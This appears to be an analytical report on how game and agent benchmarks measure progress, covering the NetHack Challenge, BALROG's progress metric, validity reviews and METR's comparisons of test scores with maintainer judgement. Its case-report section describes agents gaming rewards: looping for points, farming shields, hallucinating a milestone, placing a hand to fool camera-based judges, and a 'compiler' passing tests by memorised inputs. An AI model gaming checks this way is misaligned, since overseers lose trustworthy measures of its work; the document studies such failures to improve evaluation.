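Agents also had only two hours to play 512 games in the development phase, or about 14 seconds per game if they played them one after another. In the final phase, they had a day for 4,096 games, or about 21 seconds each. Once a game's score was safely above the median, continuing it only used up time that the other games might need.

Some agents therefore quit a game once their score passed a set limit. Hambro and colleagues saw signs of this in the second-best hand-written entry, which quit 44% of its games, and in the best neural one, which quit 46%. Quitting was the most common ending for five of the eight finalists. AutoAscend quit 34% of its games, but Hambro and colleagues don't list it among the agents that stopped early to save time, so quitting alone doesn't prove that a team used a score limit.

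Many entrants also kept their agents near the top of the dungeon, where the monsters are weaker, and scored points by killing them. The organisers call this camping. It helps a Tourist or a Healer survive, but an agent that stays there can't win, because the Amulet is at the bottom.

Camping agents can also run out of food, since they find little without exploring. Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the many deaths after fainting from hunger. About 32% of AutoAscend's games ended while its character had fainted, as did 18% and 29% of games for the next two hand-written entries. Starvation itself killed only 5 to 7% of these three agents' characters. In most of the other cases, something else ended the game while the character was helpless.

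Hunger isn't clear evidence of camping, though. AutoAscend's character fainted at some point in 93% of its games, partly because of how the program managed food. The character ate fresh corpses until it was full, then ate stored rations when it became hungry. As a last resort it prayed for help, but only once it was fainting and at least 500 turns had passed since its previous prayer.

### How much of the optimising was done by designers

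The organisers mostly attribute the camping to people's decisions, whereas the curious agent in Pong learned to keep the ball bouncing. Their post says that entrants "elected" to camp, and Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction to the top levels as intentional.

The top three entries were all hand-written, so no training algorithm could have taught them to stay near the surface. AutoAscend's developers wrote strategies for tasks such as exploring, fighting and emergency healing, and rules for when one strategy should interrupt another. In a fight, the program used a formula to score 34 possible actions and took the highest-scoring one. The developers added strategies throughout the competition.

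RAPH, which placed fourth, combined hand-written rules with a trained network. The network chose actions only when a monster was near, and the rules handled exploration. RAPH appears to have both quit games early and stayed on the first level. Since the network didn't control exploration, the designers almost certainly chose to keep RAPH on that level.

The third-best neural entry also seems to have stayed on the first level. Hambro and colleagues describe only the best hand-written, hybrid and purely neural entries in detail, so it is unclear whether this agent learned to stay there or its designers restricted it.

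KakaoBrain, the best purely neural team, relied much more on training. Each of its policies learned from 10 billion steps of play. Its designers still trained separate agents for five characters, including the Healer and the Tourist, and chose a different reward for each.

Estimates of how far the hand-written programs were ahead differ. Hambro and colleagues say that AutoAscend's median was nearly three times that of RAPH, the best neural entry. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) puts the advantage over neural approaches at more than four times, perhaps because it leaves RAPH out. According to the organisers' post, both winning teams with hand-written programs had intended to enter the neural track but found that their hand-written methods scaled better.

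The competition is therefore good evidence of what people do when a prize depends on the median score, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning would discover camping by itself. AutoAscend's developers knew NetHack well enough to write a solver for one of its puzzle levels, so they presumably knew where the Amulet was without learning it from the ranking.

### BALROG's progress metric

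Hambro and colleagues suggested that a later competition might reward milestones rather than score. But an agent can fake a milestone too. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an agent made itself hallucinate so that it appeared to have reached the Oracle, a character deeper in the dungeon. Paglieri and colleagues instead used human games to decide how much each stage is worth.

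*BALROG* started with a large collection of human games and recorded the dungeon level and experience level that each player reached, and whether the player won. For each dungeon level and each experience level, it calculated the share of players reaching that level who went on to win. Characters gain experience levels mainly by killing monsters. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, the scales run to dungeon level 50 and experience level 30.

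An agent's progress in a game is the higher of the two values:

progress = max(p_depth(d), p_exp(x)),

where d is the deepest dungeon level it reached and x its highest experience level. Paglieri and colleagues set both curves to 0% at level 1, where every game begins, and count a win as 100%.

The depth curve has to rise, because every winner goes all the way down. If W players win and N_d players reach level d, then p_depth(d) = W/N_d. W is the same at every depth, while N_d falls as players die. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 10,000 players win.

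| Dungeon level | Players who reach it | Share who go on to win |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,000 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 5% |
| 10 | 500 | 20% |

The credit for reaching a level therefore depends on how many human players died before it. If the server attracted many more beginners who died on level 3, the credit for level 2 would fall, even though the game and the agent had not changed.

Gemini 1.5 Pro played the best single game in the 2024 tests, reaching dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Over five games, it averaged 0.48% progress with a standard error of 0.48%. The mean and standard error can be equal only if four of the five games scored zero, so the best game scored 5 × 0.48%, or 2.4%. This means that about one in 42 human players who reached that dungeon level or that experience level, whichever gave the higher value, went on to win.

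Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, used the same metric on other models. One small model, Gemma-4-E2B, reached the second dungeon level in three of 64 games and never went deeper. Its average progress was 0.08%. If the other 61 games scored zero, those three averaged about 1.7% each, so taking one staircase earns roughly that much credit.

### An agent that dives

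A person who reaches dungeon level 10 has usually collected armour, gained experience and learned which monsters to avoid. These help the player get there and win later. An agent that runs for the stairs reaches the same depth without them.

Suppose 90% of players who reach level 10 are well prepared and win 22% of the time, while the rest have rushed and win 2% of the time. The average is 20%, so the metric gives an agent that rushed a 20% chance of winning when its real chance is at most 2%. Rewarding depth would make this worse by producing more such agents, which is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call the causal form of Goodhart's law.

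Because the metric takes the higher of the two values, an agent that does well on only one of them can still score well. The table continues the invented example and assumes that experience level 8 is worth 10%.

| Agent | Dungeon level | Experience level | Higher value | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diver | 10 | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| Camper | 1 | 8 | 10% | 0% |
| Balanced player | 5 | 8 | 10% | 5% |

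The diver gets the highest progress score, and the camper ties with the balanced player. Taking the lower value would put the balanced player first, but it would also give a low score to a strong character that had only just started to descend. It might be better to estimate the chance of winning from depth and experience together, although this would be difficult for a diver because few people reach dungeon level 10 at experience level 1.

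Learning to find the stairs isn't especially hard. In 2020, Küttler and colleagues trained an agent just to reach the staircase to the next level, and it succeeded in 77% of games with one of their starting characters. If it had gone down the stairs each time it reached them and then died, it would have averaged about 1.3% progress. Only one of the 13 language models that Paglieri and colleagues tested with text input averaged more than that.

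The 2021 competition can also be used to check whether human chances of winning apply to agents. Its agents played half a million evaluation games and never won. If only one in ten of those games got past the first dungeon level, and each of those 50,000 games had the same 1.7% chance of ending in a win as a human player's, the agents would have won about 850 times. The human relationship between depth and winning therefore failed to hold even though nobody had optimised these agents for the progress metric, which didn't exist yet.

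A progress value of 5% therefore doesn't mean an agent has a 5% chance of winning. The metric may still rank agents sensibly if those that go deeper or gain more experience are generally better players.

### Language models and trained agents

When Paglieri and colleagues tested 13 language models on NetHack in 2024, the best, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% progress, about what an agent would get for taking one staircase in every game. Seven models scored exactly 0%, so the metric couldn't rank them, just as win counts couldn't rank the 2021 entries. Some of these failures had little to do with fighting or exploring, because models often climbed the stairs out of the dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game at once. Several of them had correctly described this rule when asked.

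Cupiał and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them newer, and varied how the models controlled the game. Some agents chose single commands, such as a step east. Others chose from 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level, fighting a monster or going down the stairs. A third group could use both. Every agent played a human Valkyrie for at most 5,000 steps. The researchers also trained two small models with reinforcement learning, using the change in game score as the reward.

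| Agent | Controls | Average score | Progress | Dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Single commands | 233 | 1.78% | 1.50 |
| GPT-5 | Skills | 1,279 | 4.64% | 5.73 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Single commands | 171 | 1.45% | 1.05 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Both | 104 | 1.37% | 2.36 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, untrained | Single commands | 36 | 0.29% | 1.17 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, untrained | Skills | 216 | 1.49% | 2.45 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, trained on score | Single commands | 335 | 1.94% | 1.54 |
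| Qwen-3.5-4B, trained on score | Skills | 675 | 4.36% | 5.51 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, imitation first, then score | Skills | 1,016 | 5.25% | 5.86 |

"Untrained" here means without extra training on NetHack. The last agent first learned to imitate games played by Gemma-4-31B.

With single commands, GPT-5, a model from 2025, did only slightly better than o1-preview, though the comparison is rough because the set-ups differed. With skills, it reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games, compared with 3% with single commands. Much of the improvement in these results therefore comes from code that people wrote. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so the table doesn't show how well the best models of late 2026 would play.

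All these agents score far below AutoAscend's median of 5,300. The comparison isn't exact. The 5,000-step limit cut off games that might have earned more points, but AutoAscend had to play weak characters as well as Valkyries.

### Where score and progress disagree

Score and progress rank the 14 models playing with skills almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99 and only two of the 91 pairs in opposite orders. Paglieri and colleagues replaced the score partly because people can win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million. This range makes score a poor way to compare winners, but it matters little for agents that die within the first few levels, where surviving longer tends to increase points, depth and experience together.

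The two measures disagree about the best agents in the table. GPT-5 with skills has the higher score, 1,279 against 1,016, but the Qwen model that began with imitation has the higher progress, 5.25% against 4.64%. Either lead could be due to chance, since the difference in score is about 1.5 times its standard error and the difference in progress is about equal to its own. The two reversals among the 14 models are also well within the margins of error.

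Gemma-4-31B with single commands left the first dungeon level in at most three of its 64 games, yet its progress was slightly higher than that of Gemma-4-E2B with both kinds of control, which reached dungeon level 2.36 on average. Nearly all of Gemma-4-31B's progress must have come from its experience level. An agent can therefore earn progress near the surface, much as the 2021 entries earned points there.

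The trained Qwen agents had the score itself as their reward. With single commands, training raised the average score about ninefold, but the agent still reached only dungeon level 1.54 on average. This trained agent beat the untrained agent with skills on both score and progress, although the untrained agent went almost a full level deeper. That difference is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

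This is closer to learned camping than anything Hambro and colleagues document in detail, but the agent may not have been avoiding the stairs. An agent using single commands needs a long series of correct moves to find them, while a monster may walk up to the character. With skills, an agent can go down a known staircase in one decision, and training on the same reward took the Qwen agent from level 2.45 to level 5.51. In that case, optimising the score also improved depth and progress, at least over the first few levels of a dungeon with more than fifty.

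## Case reports from watching agents play

The averages for the trained Qwen agent don't show whether it avoided the stairs or just failed to find them. Someone would have to watch its games to find out. Researchers who watch their agents sometimes discover that a metric is rising because of behaviour nobody intended, and they have mostly shared these stories informally. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, including 16 new ones directly from the researchers involved. The rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts.

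In the cases below, the metric left something unspecified: whether an event could count repeatedly, who had to do the work, whether the game had to continue, or whether the event had to be real.

### Events that count repeatedly

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained with these points as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets reappeared after a boat knocked them over, and it circled there, timing its laps to hit them as they returned. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

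Suppose one boat hits 50 targets on its way to the finish. In the same time, another circles the lagoon 20 times and hits three targets on each lap, for a total of 60, or 20% more.

OpenAI had put the game in an internal benchmark, assuming the score would reflect finishing the race, but found that it didn't when it trained the agent. OpenAI reported no fix in its post, but suggested having agents imitate human players, collecting human feedback on episodes, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games.

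DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward uses a value Φ(s) for each state s, such as how far the boat has got around the course. The reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over T steps, the discounted rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the terms in between cancel. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards over a lap that ends where it began add up to 0.

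Training on such a reward would remove the incentive to circle, but the benchmark would remain flawed because a circling boat would still get a higher in-game score than one that finished.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced 14 small battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the other side. The metric is the share of battles won. The default training reward also gives points for damage and kills.

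Some units have a shield that absorbs damage before their health does and recharges if nobody hits the unit for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to let enemy shields recharge so that they could damage the shields again. In the invented example below, each of five enemies has 100 points of health and 50 of shield. The reward is 1 per point of damage, 10 per kill and 200 for winning.

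| Strategy | Reward for damage | Reward for kills | Reward for winning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill all five enemies | 750 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Drain every shield ten times and kill nobody | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |

The benchmark counts a battle as lost when time runs out, so agents that never kill their enemies get a high return but a low win rate. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports this pattern in a battle between three long-range units and five close-combat fighters. The agents soon won almost every time, but later in training their return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.

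Agents win this battle by shooting, retreating and shooting again, so they had to change little to start farming shields. An evaluator who saw only the return would have preferred the later agents, although they won less often. Dharna and colleagues write that the benchmark's designers patched the exploit. If so, the patch didn't prevent what looks like the same behaviour in 2021.

Peter Whidden rewarded an agent playing Pokémon Red for finding new screens. A program stored shrunken copies of past screens, and the agent earned a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. This got the agent out of its starting room, but it then stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden examined the spot and found that animated water, flowers and people walking around kept producing new images. When he raised the threshold for novelty, the agent went on to explore the rest of the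 map.

Burda and colleagues demonstrated this weakness of novelty rewards by adding a television to a maze. Pokémon Red, an ordinary commercial game, exposes the same weakness without any such addition.

Counting each milestone once per episode, as Crafter and Neural MMO do, prevents such loops. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a milder limit in NetHack. It had a language model choose between pairs of in-game messages, trained a reward function on the choices, and divided the reward for each message by N^β, where N is how often the message has appeared in the episode. If β were 1, a message would earn a tenth as much on its tenth appearance as on its first, and a thousand appearances would earn about 7.5 times as much as one. NetHack's own score has no such limit on kills, which is why camping near the surface raised scores in the NetHack Challenge.

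### Who did the work

In early experiments for the StarCraft benchmark, researchers trained agents without extra rewards for damage or kills. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards went up and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the team looked at the behaviour, they saw that the units had left the area where the agents controlled them, and the game's built-in AI had taken over and fought the battles fairly competently. The designers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

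This failure is harder to detect from the numbers than shield farming, because the win rate rises too. The wins were real, but they came from a program that nobody was trying to evaluate.

Agents can also get credit for work they didn't do because an idle StarCraft II unit normally fires back when an enemy attacks it. Samvelyan and colleagues gave the agents modified copies of the units that don't respond automatically, so the agents have to order every attack themselves.

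Researchers often help language-model agents on purpose, which also makes it unclear how much of a score is due to the model. In the NetHack tests by Cupiał and colleagues, GPT-5 got much further with hand-written skills than with single commands. The researchers published both results, so readers can see how much the skills helped. A leaderboard that listed only the higher result would credit the model with route-finding done by the programmers' code.

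### Whether the game is still going on

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presents a program that plays Nintendo games without knowing their rules. It uses a short recording of a person playing to infer which values in the console's memory represent progress, then searches for button presses that increase those values.

The program compares values lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. In a game with levels, for example, it could rank a later level above an earlier one regardless of the character's position, and compare positions only when the levels are equal.

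In Tetris, the program paused the game just before losing and left it paused. Losing would presumably have reset some of the values the program was trying to raise, while pausing preserved them.

Murphy's program maximised inferred progress rather than survival time, so its pausing isn't direct evidence of how an agent trained on lifetime would behave. But if a lifetime metric kept counting while the game was paused, the program would get the highest possible lifetime. Counting the pieces placed instead would remove the benefit of pausing.

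Agents can also avoid the intended game without stopping it. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2020 experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek. In early versions the arena had no edges. The hiders, who had a head start, always won by picking up a wall and running backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for crossing them, and the hiders then had to learn to build shelters.

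In a 2018 experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, and could make a fireball disappear as it formed. Such a policy does well in the imitation but fails in the real game, where the monsters don't respond to the player's movements this way. Crafter agents such as DreamerV2 and EMERALD also practise inside learned models, but their scores come from the real game, so a trick that works only in the model wouldn't raise them.

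### Whether the event was real

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft with a simulated keyboard and mouse. They first trained it to imitate people in online videos, then trained it on rewards for obtaining particular items.

A player can craft an item by choosing it from a recipe book, which moves the materials into a grid. If the player closes the inventory before the grid fills, the item can appear in the inventory without being crafted or using up any materials. The agent learned to do this to get the reward for a crafting table. But a table obtained this way can't be used, so the agent couldn't go on to make a wooden pickaxe.

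The reward function counted the item from phantom crafting, but the game doesn't record a crafting event. Baker and colleagues had access to both the inventory and in-game statistics, so comparing the two could expose the problem. Checking whether the agent ever makes anything at the table would also expose it.

The agent didn't get stuck in this way when the researchers started from a model trained mainly on the first few minutes of human games. They suggested that this model had a stronger tendency to craft properly. Once an agent regularly makes better tools, it also loses more in later rewards from a phantom table than it gains immediately. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did only one training run per experiment, so chance may account for some of the difference.

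The hallucinating NetHack agent also earned a reward without completing its task, which was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent received 50 points when the Oracle appeared next to it. Klissarov and colleagues combined this reward with their language-model reward and reached a success rate of about 30%. Nobody had previously reported meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

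Inspecting the agent's games revealed that it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations when eaten. It killed and ate the mold, then found another monster and left it alone, even if it attacked. While the agent hallucinates, other monsters change appearance at random, and eventually one may look like the Oracle.

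The agent doesn't fight back because killing the monster early would lose most of the chance that it will look like the Oracle at some point. If a monster takes on one of 400 appearances at random each turn, it has only a 0.25% chance of looking like the Oracle on any one turn, but about a 39% chance of doing so at least once in 200 turns.

The agent trained on the Oracle reward alone didn't discover this trick, and the language-model reward alone generally produced sensible play, so testing each reward separately would have missed the problem. When Klissarov and colleagues counted a success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating, their method still worked, but less often. When they reworded the language model's instructions without changing the meaning much, the resulting agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle.

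Language models can also produce fake milestones in writing. A 2024 system called ACES used one model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills they required, to fill an archive with every combination of skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that falsely described its simple code as requiring advanced skills. The second model's labels followed the comments, so the archive looked diverse when it wasn't. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code. The "compiler" that Zhao and colleagues found in 2026 similarly passed the visible tests by looking up memorised test inputs, although it wasn't a working compiler.

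### What case reports can establish

A well-documented case proves that a failure is possible and can also reveal the mechanism. The evidence for the mechanism is strongest when changing the suspected cause also changes the behaviour. Whidden's explanation passed this test, because the agent moved on when animated scenery stopped earning rewards. For the 2021 StarCraft result, *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* infers shield farming from the rules and the training curves. Training the same agents without a reward for shield damage would be a more direct test.

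Case reports can't show how common these failures are. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI", but they chose their 26 cases for being surprising, and nobody counted the agents that researchers watched without seeing anything odd. Eight of the 26 are mainly about useful discoveries or superhuman play rather than failures.

The selection can also hide failures, because a failure like a burning boat going in circles is easier to notice and makes a better story than a subtle one. The Neural MMO team that walked in straight lines finished among the top five, so an organiser who looked only at the results would have had little reason to investigate.

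Stories can also change as people retell them. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, although OpenAI ran it in Universe, its own software for training agents. They give the hallucinating agent a success rate of 40%, but the original paper reports about 30%. They are also inconsistent about the order of the two StarCraft exploits. In one passage, agents leave the controlled area after the designers have patched the shield exploit, but in another they leave it in the first experiments.

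These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the exploits. However, Dharna and colleagues could mislead readers when they write that many high-scoring agents in the NetHack Challenge "learned" to camp, because the agents' designers mostly chose that strategy. When Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on the game's score alone, it instead rushed down the dungeon, even though it was too weak for the monsters there.

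To estimate how often an exploit occurs, researchers would have to watch a random sample of episodes, including those with ordinary scores, and decide beforehand what counts as an exploit. If an agent exploits the game in 5% of its episodes, the chance of seeing no exploit in 60 random episodes is about 4.6%. Sixty random episodes without an exploit are fairly good evidence that this agent's rate is below 5%. They are no evidence about other agents, so estimating how many agents on a benchmark use exploits also requires a random sample of agents.

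Watching an agent can also mislead. In a 2017 experiment, people judged from video clips whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle, and the researchers had to add visual cues for depth. Someone who saw only the final screen of a successful game by the hallucinating NetHack agent would see the Oracle beside it, and the only sign of trouble might be the word "Hallu" in the status line at the bottom.

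## Reviews of how benchmarks choose and report metrics

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the term construct validity to AI benchmarks and defines it as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. Psychologists have long used the term for how well a test measures something they can't observe directly, such as personality. Agent metrics raise the same problem, since a picture of the Oracle on the screen doesn't prove that an agent found the Oracle, and an agent can record a large exploration distance without exploring.

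### Three meanings of exploration

"Exploration" can mean getting far from the start, covering a lot of ground or finding new things. Suppose three agents each take 224 steps on a large map. The first walks straight along a beach. The second starts in a corner of a 15-by-15-tile forest and searches it row by row. The third walks a square loop, 56 tiles on each side, through several regions and back to its start. The resource counts are invented.

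| Agent | Distance at the end | Furthest distance | Tiles visited | Kinds of resource found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach walk | 224 | 224 | 225 | 2 |
| Forest search | 28 | 28 | 225 | 6 |
| Loop | 0 | 112 | 224 | 9 |

The agent on the beach gets by far the furthest but finds the least. The agent on the loop finds the most, but its distance is 112 if the evaluator records its furthest point and 0 if they record its last. It is unclear which of these the 2021 Neural MMO table uses. Counting tiles doesn't distinguish the three agents, because almost every step took each of them onto a new tile.

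Bean and colleagues list several narrower kinds of validity that an evaluator can check. A test has content validity if it covers every important aspect of the ability. Exploration distance lacks content validity because it leaves out what the agent finds. Convergent validity requires a metric to agree with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity requires it to agree less with measures of different things. In the Neural MMO table, exploration distance tracked lifetime as closely as it tracked achievement, so it may partly measure how long an agent lived. Predictive validity is how well a metric predicts later performance, which an evaluator could test by checking whether the agents that travel furthest in one world also find the most resources in the next.

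*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports distance and discoveries separately for an agent that used the language model GPT-4 to write programs that play Minecraft. According to the paper, the agent obtained 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods, and travelled 2.3 times as far.

The item count isn't a pure measure of exploration either. In Minecraft, a player can get four different items from one tree by turning a log into planks, and the planks into sticks and a crafting table. The developers had also told GPT-4 to discover as many diverse things as possible, which is close to what the item count measures. They hadn't told it to travel far, so distance is the more independent of the two results, although it reveals less about what the agent discovered.

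### What the reviewers found

Bean and colleagues examined how often designers deal with such questions. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found 2,189 that matched their search for language model benchmarks. A small language model screened these for relevance and left 522. A team of 29 experts then read them and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

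About 78% of these papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so about 59% of the papers had either no definition or a contested one. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their tasks from datasets that happened to be available. Only 16% used error margins or statistical tests when comparing models. In addition, 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 32% compared the models with people.

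The search terms probably excluded most game benchmarks for trained agents, such as Crafter and Neural MMO, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for them. The reviewers' judgements were also fairly subjective. When two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages also describe what authors wrote down, and a benchmark can be valid even if its authors never argued that it was.

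*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two requirements for agent benchmarks. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the target ability. Outcome validity means that the evaluation reports success if and only if the agent succeeded at the task. Each requirement can fail in either direction, and several of the game examples show such failures.

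| Requirement | Too much credit | Too little credit |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | A random Crafter agent unlocks Wake Up without looking for shelter | An expert never eats a plant because cows are better food |
| Outcome validity | A hallucinating NetHack agent gets credit for finding the Oracle | A correct program fails a test written for one particular design |

One of the paper's examples is τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. In some of them, the right response is to leave the customer's records unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can pass. Such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. A do-nothing agent takes almost no resources to run, so any benchmark's designers could include one as a control. Li and colleagues similarly recommend training on wrong rewards as a control.

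The paper estimates that flaws like this can distort measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. It turns the two requirements into a checklist and adds a third part on reporting. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimate of the agents' performance by 33%. This is evidence that the checklist helps, but it comes from one benchmark and from the people who wrote the checklist.

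Other researchers have since used it. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests agents that try to improve published machine-learning methods. The researchers found shortcuts in pilot runs on unprepared code, then closed them. In the final version, the agents can't reach the test data, and a separate agent computes every score with standard code. The researchers say the main remaining gap is the lack of a comparison with human scientists.

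A checklist also works only if benchmark designers publish enough information to fill it in. In a recent batch of reviews by the research group Epoch AI, listed in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the reviewers verified one benchmark, judged three flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on another four for lack of information.

### Mean, median and interquartile mean

A benchmark with many games must combine their scores, and the method used can determine how agents rank even if each game's score is valid. In this invented example, three agents play eight games, and a typical person scores 100.

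| Agent | Scores on the eight games | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 1,000 | 145 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 60, 65, 70, 70, 75, 75, 80, 85 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 |

The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results. A different agent ranks first on each statistic. A ranks first on the mean because of one extraordinary game, while the median does not reflect B's three complete failures.

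*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) showed that the ranking of well-known Atari agents can depend on how scores are combined across games. It recommended the interquartile mean, which one extreme game can't dominate and which varies less than the median from one set of runs to the next. It also recommended reporting error margins, since researchers often ran an agent only a few times per game. The 16% that Bean and colleagues found suggests that language-model researchers had not taken up that advice by 2024.

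If an agent fails completely on a quarter of the games, slightly improving those results may not change its interquartile mean. Crafter's geometric average gives extra weight to such improvements, so an evaluator has to decide whether early progress on the hardest tasks should count.

### Human judgement of the same work

Comparing an automatic score with expert judgement of the same work tests validity more directly than comparing two automatic scores. This is possible in programming, where the maintainers of a shared project decide whether to merge proposed changes.

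In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. METR scored the agent's code with tests that the human programmers had written for their own solutions. The agent passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge.

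All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task. But four is a small sample. Even if half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, there would be a 6% chance that none of these four were.

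METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 submissions from five models without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of those. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other, or with their own past decisions, so a model shouldn't lose points for every rejection. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose work the maintainers accepted 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

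Even after adjusting for the human baseline, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the submissions that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points, making the tests look considerably worse than they are.

The tests also miss differences between models in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. It is less clear whether the tests exaggerate progress over time. The automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1.

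METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while people usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for the models of late 2026.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed submissions for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

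In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, so an employer who looked only at the index would have expected similar work from both.

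Two tasks could account for the gap, because with 11 tasks, scoring 0 instead of 100 on one of them lowers a model's average by 9 points. The grades also reflect what one research group wants from its staff. They are good evidence that models with equal index scores can differ greatly in useful work, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 would be better in another workplace.

### Remedies and their costs

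The easiest remedy is to publish every component of a composite score. The 22 success rates that Hafner published show why PPO outscored Rainbow on Crafter. Lee does something similar for the Epoch index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, so a programmer might reasonably choose the model with the lower composite score. The October brief by Mantell and Stewart gives Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, a change as large as GPT-6 Astra's original lead, probably because Epoch had re-estimated the index.

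Researchers who use more metrics can more easily find a flattering one, unless they name the main metric in advance, which takes no extra work. If an evaluator compares two equally good agents on six independent metrics, each agent has a 98% chance of leading on at least one.

Milestones that count only once are also easy to implement, and they prevent loops like the boat's in CoastRunners. They wouldn't have prevented the phantom crafting table or the hallucinated Oracle, because neither depended on repetition. They also discard evidence of how reliably an agent can repeat an achievement. Pairing milestones, such as planting a sapling and eating the plant, makes them more informative, but designers have to know the game well enough to choose sensible pairs.

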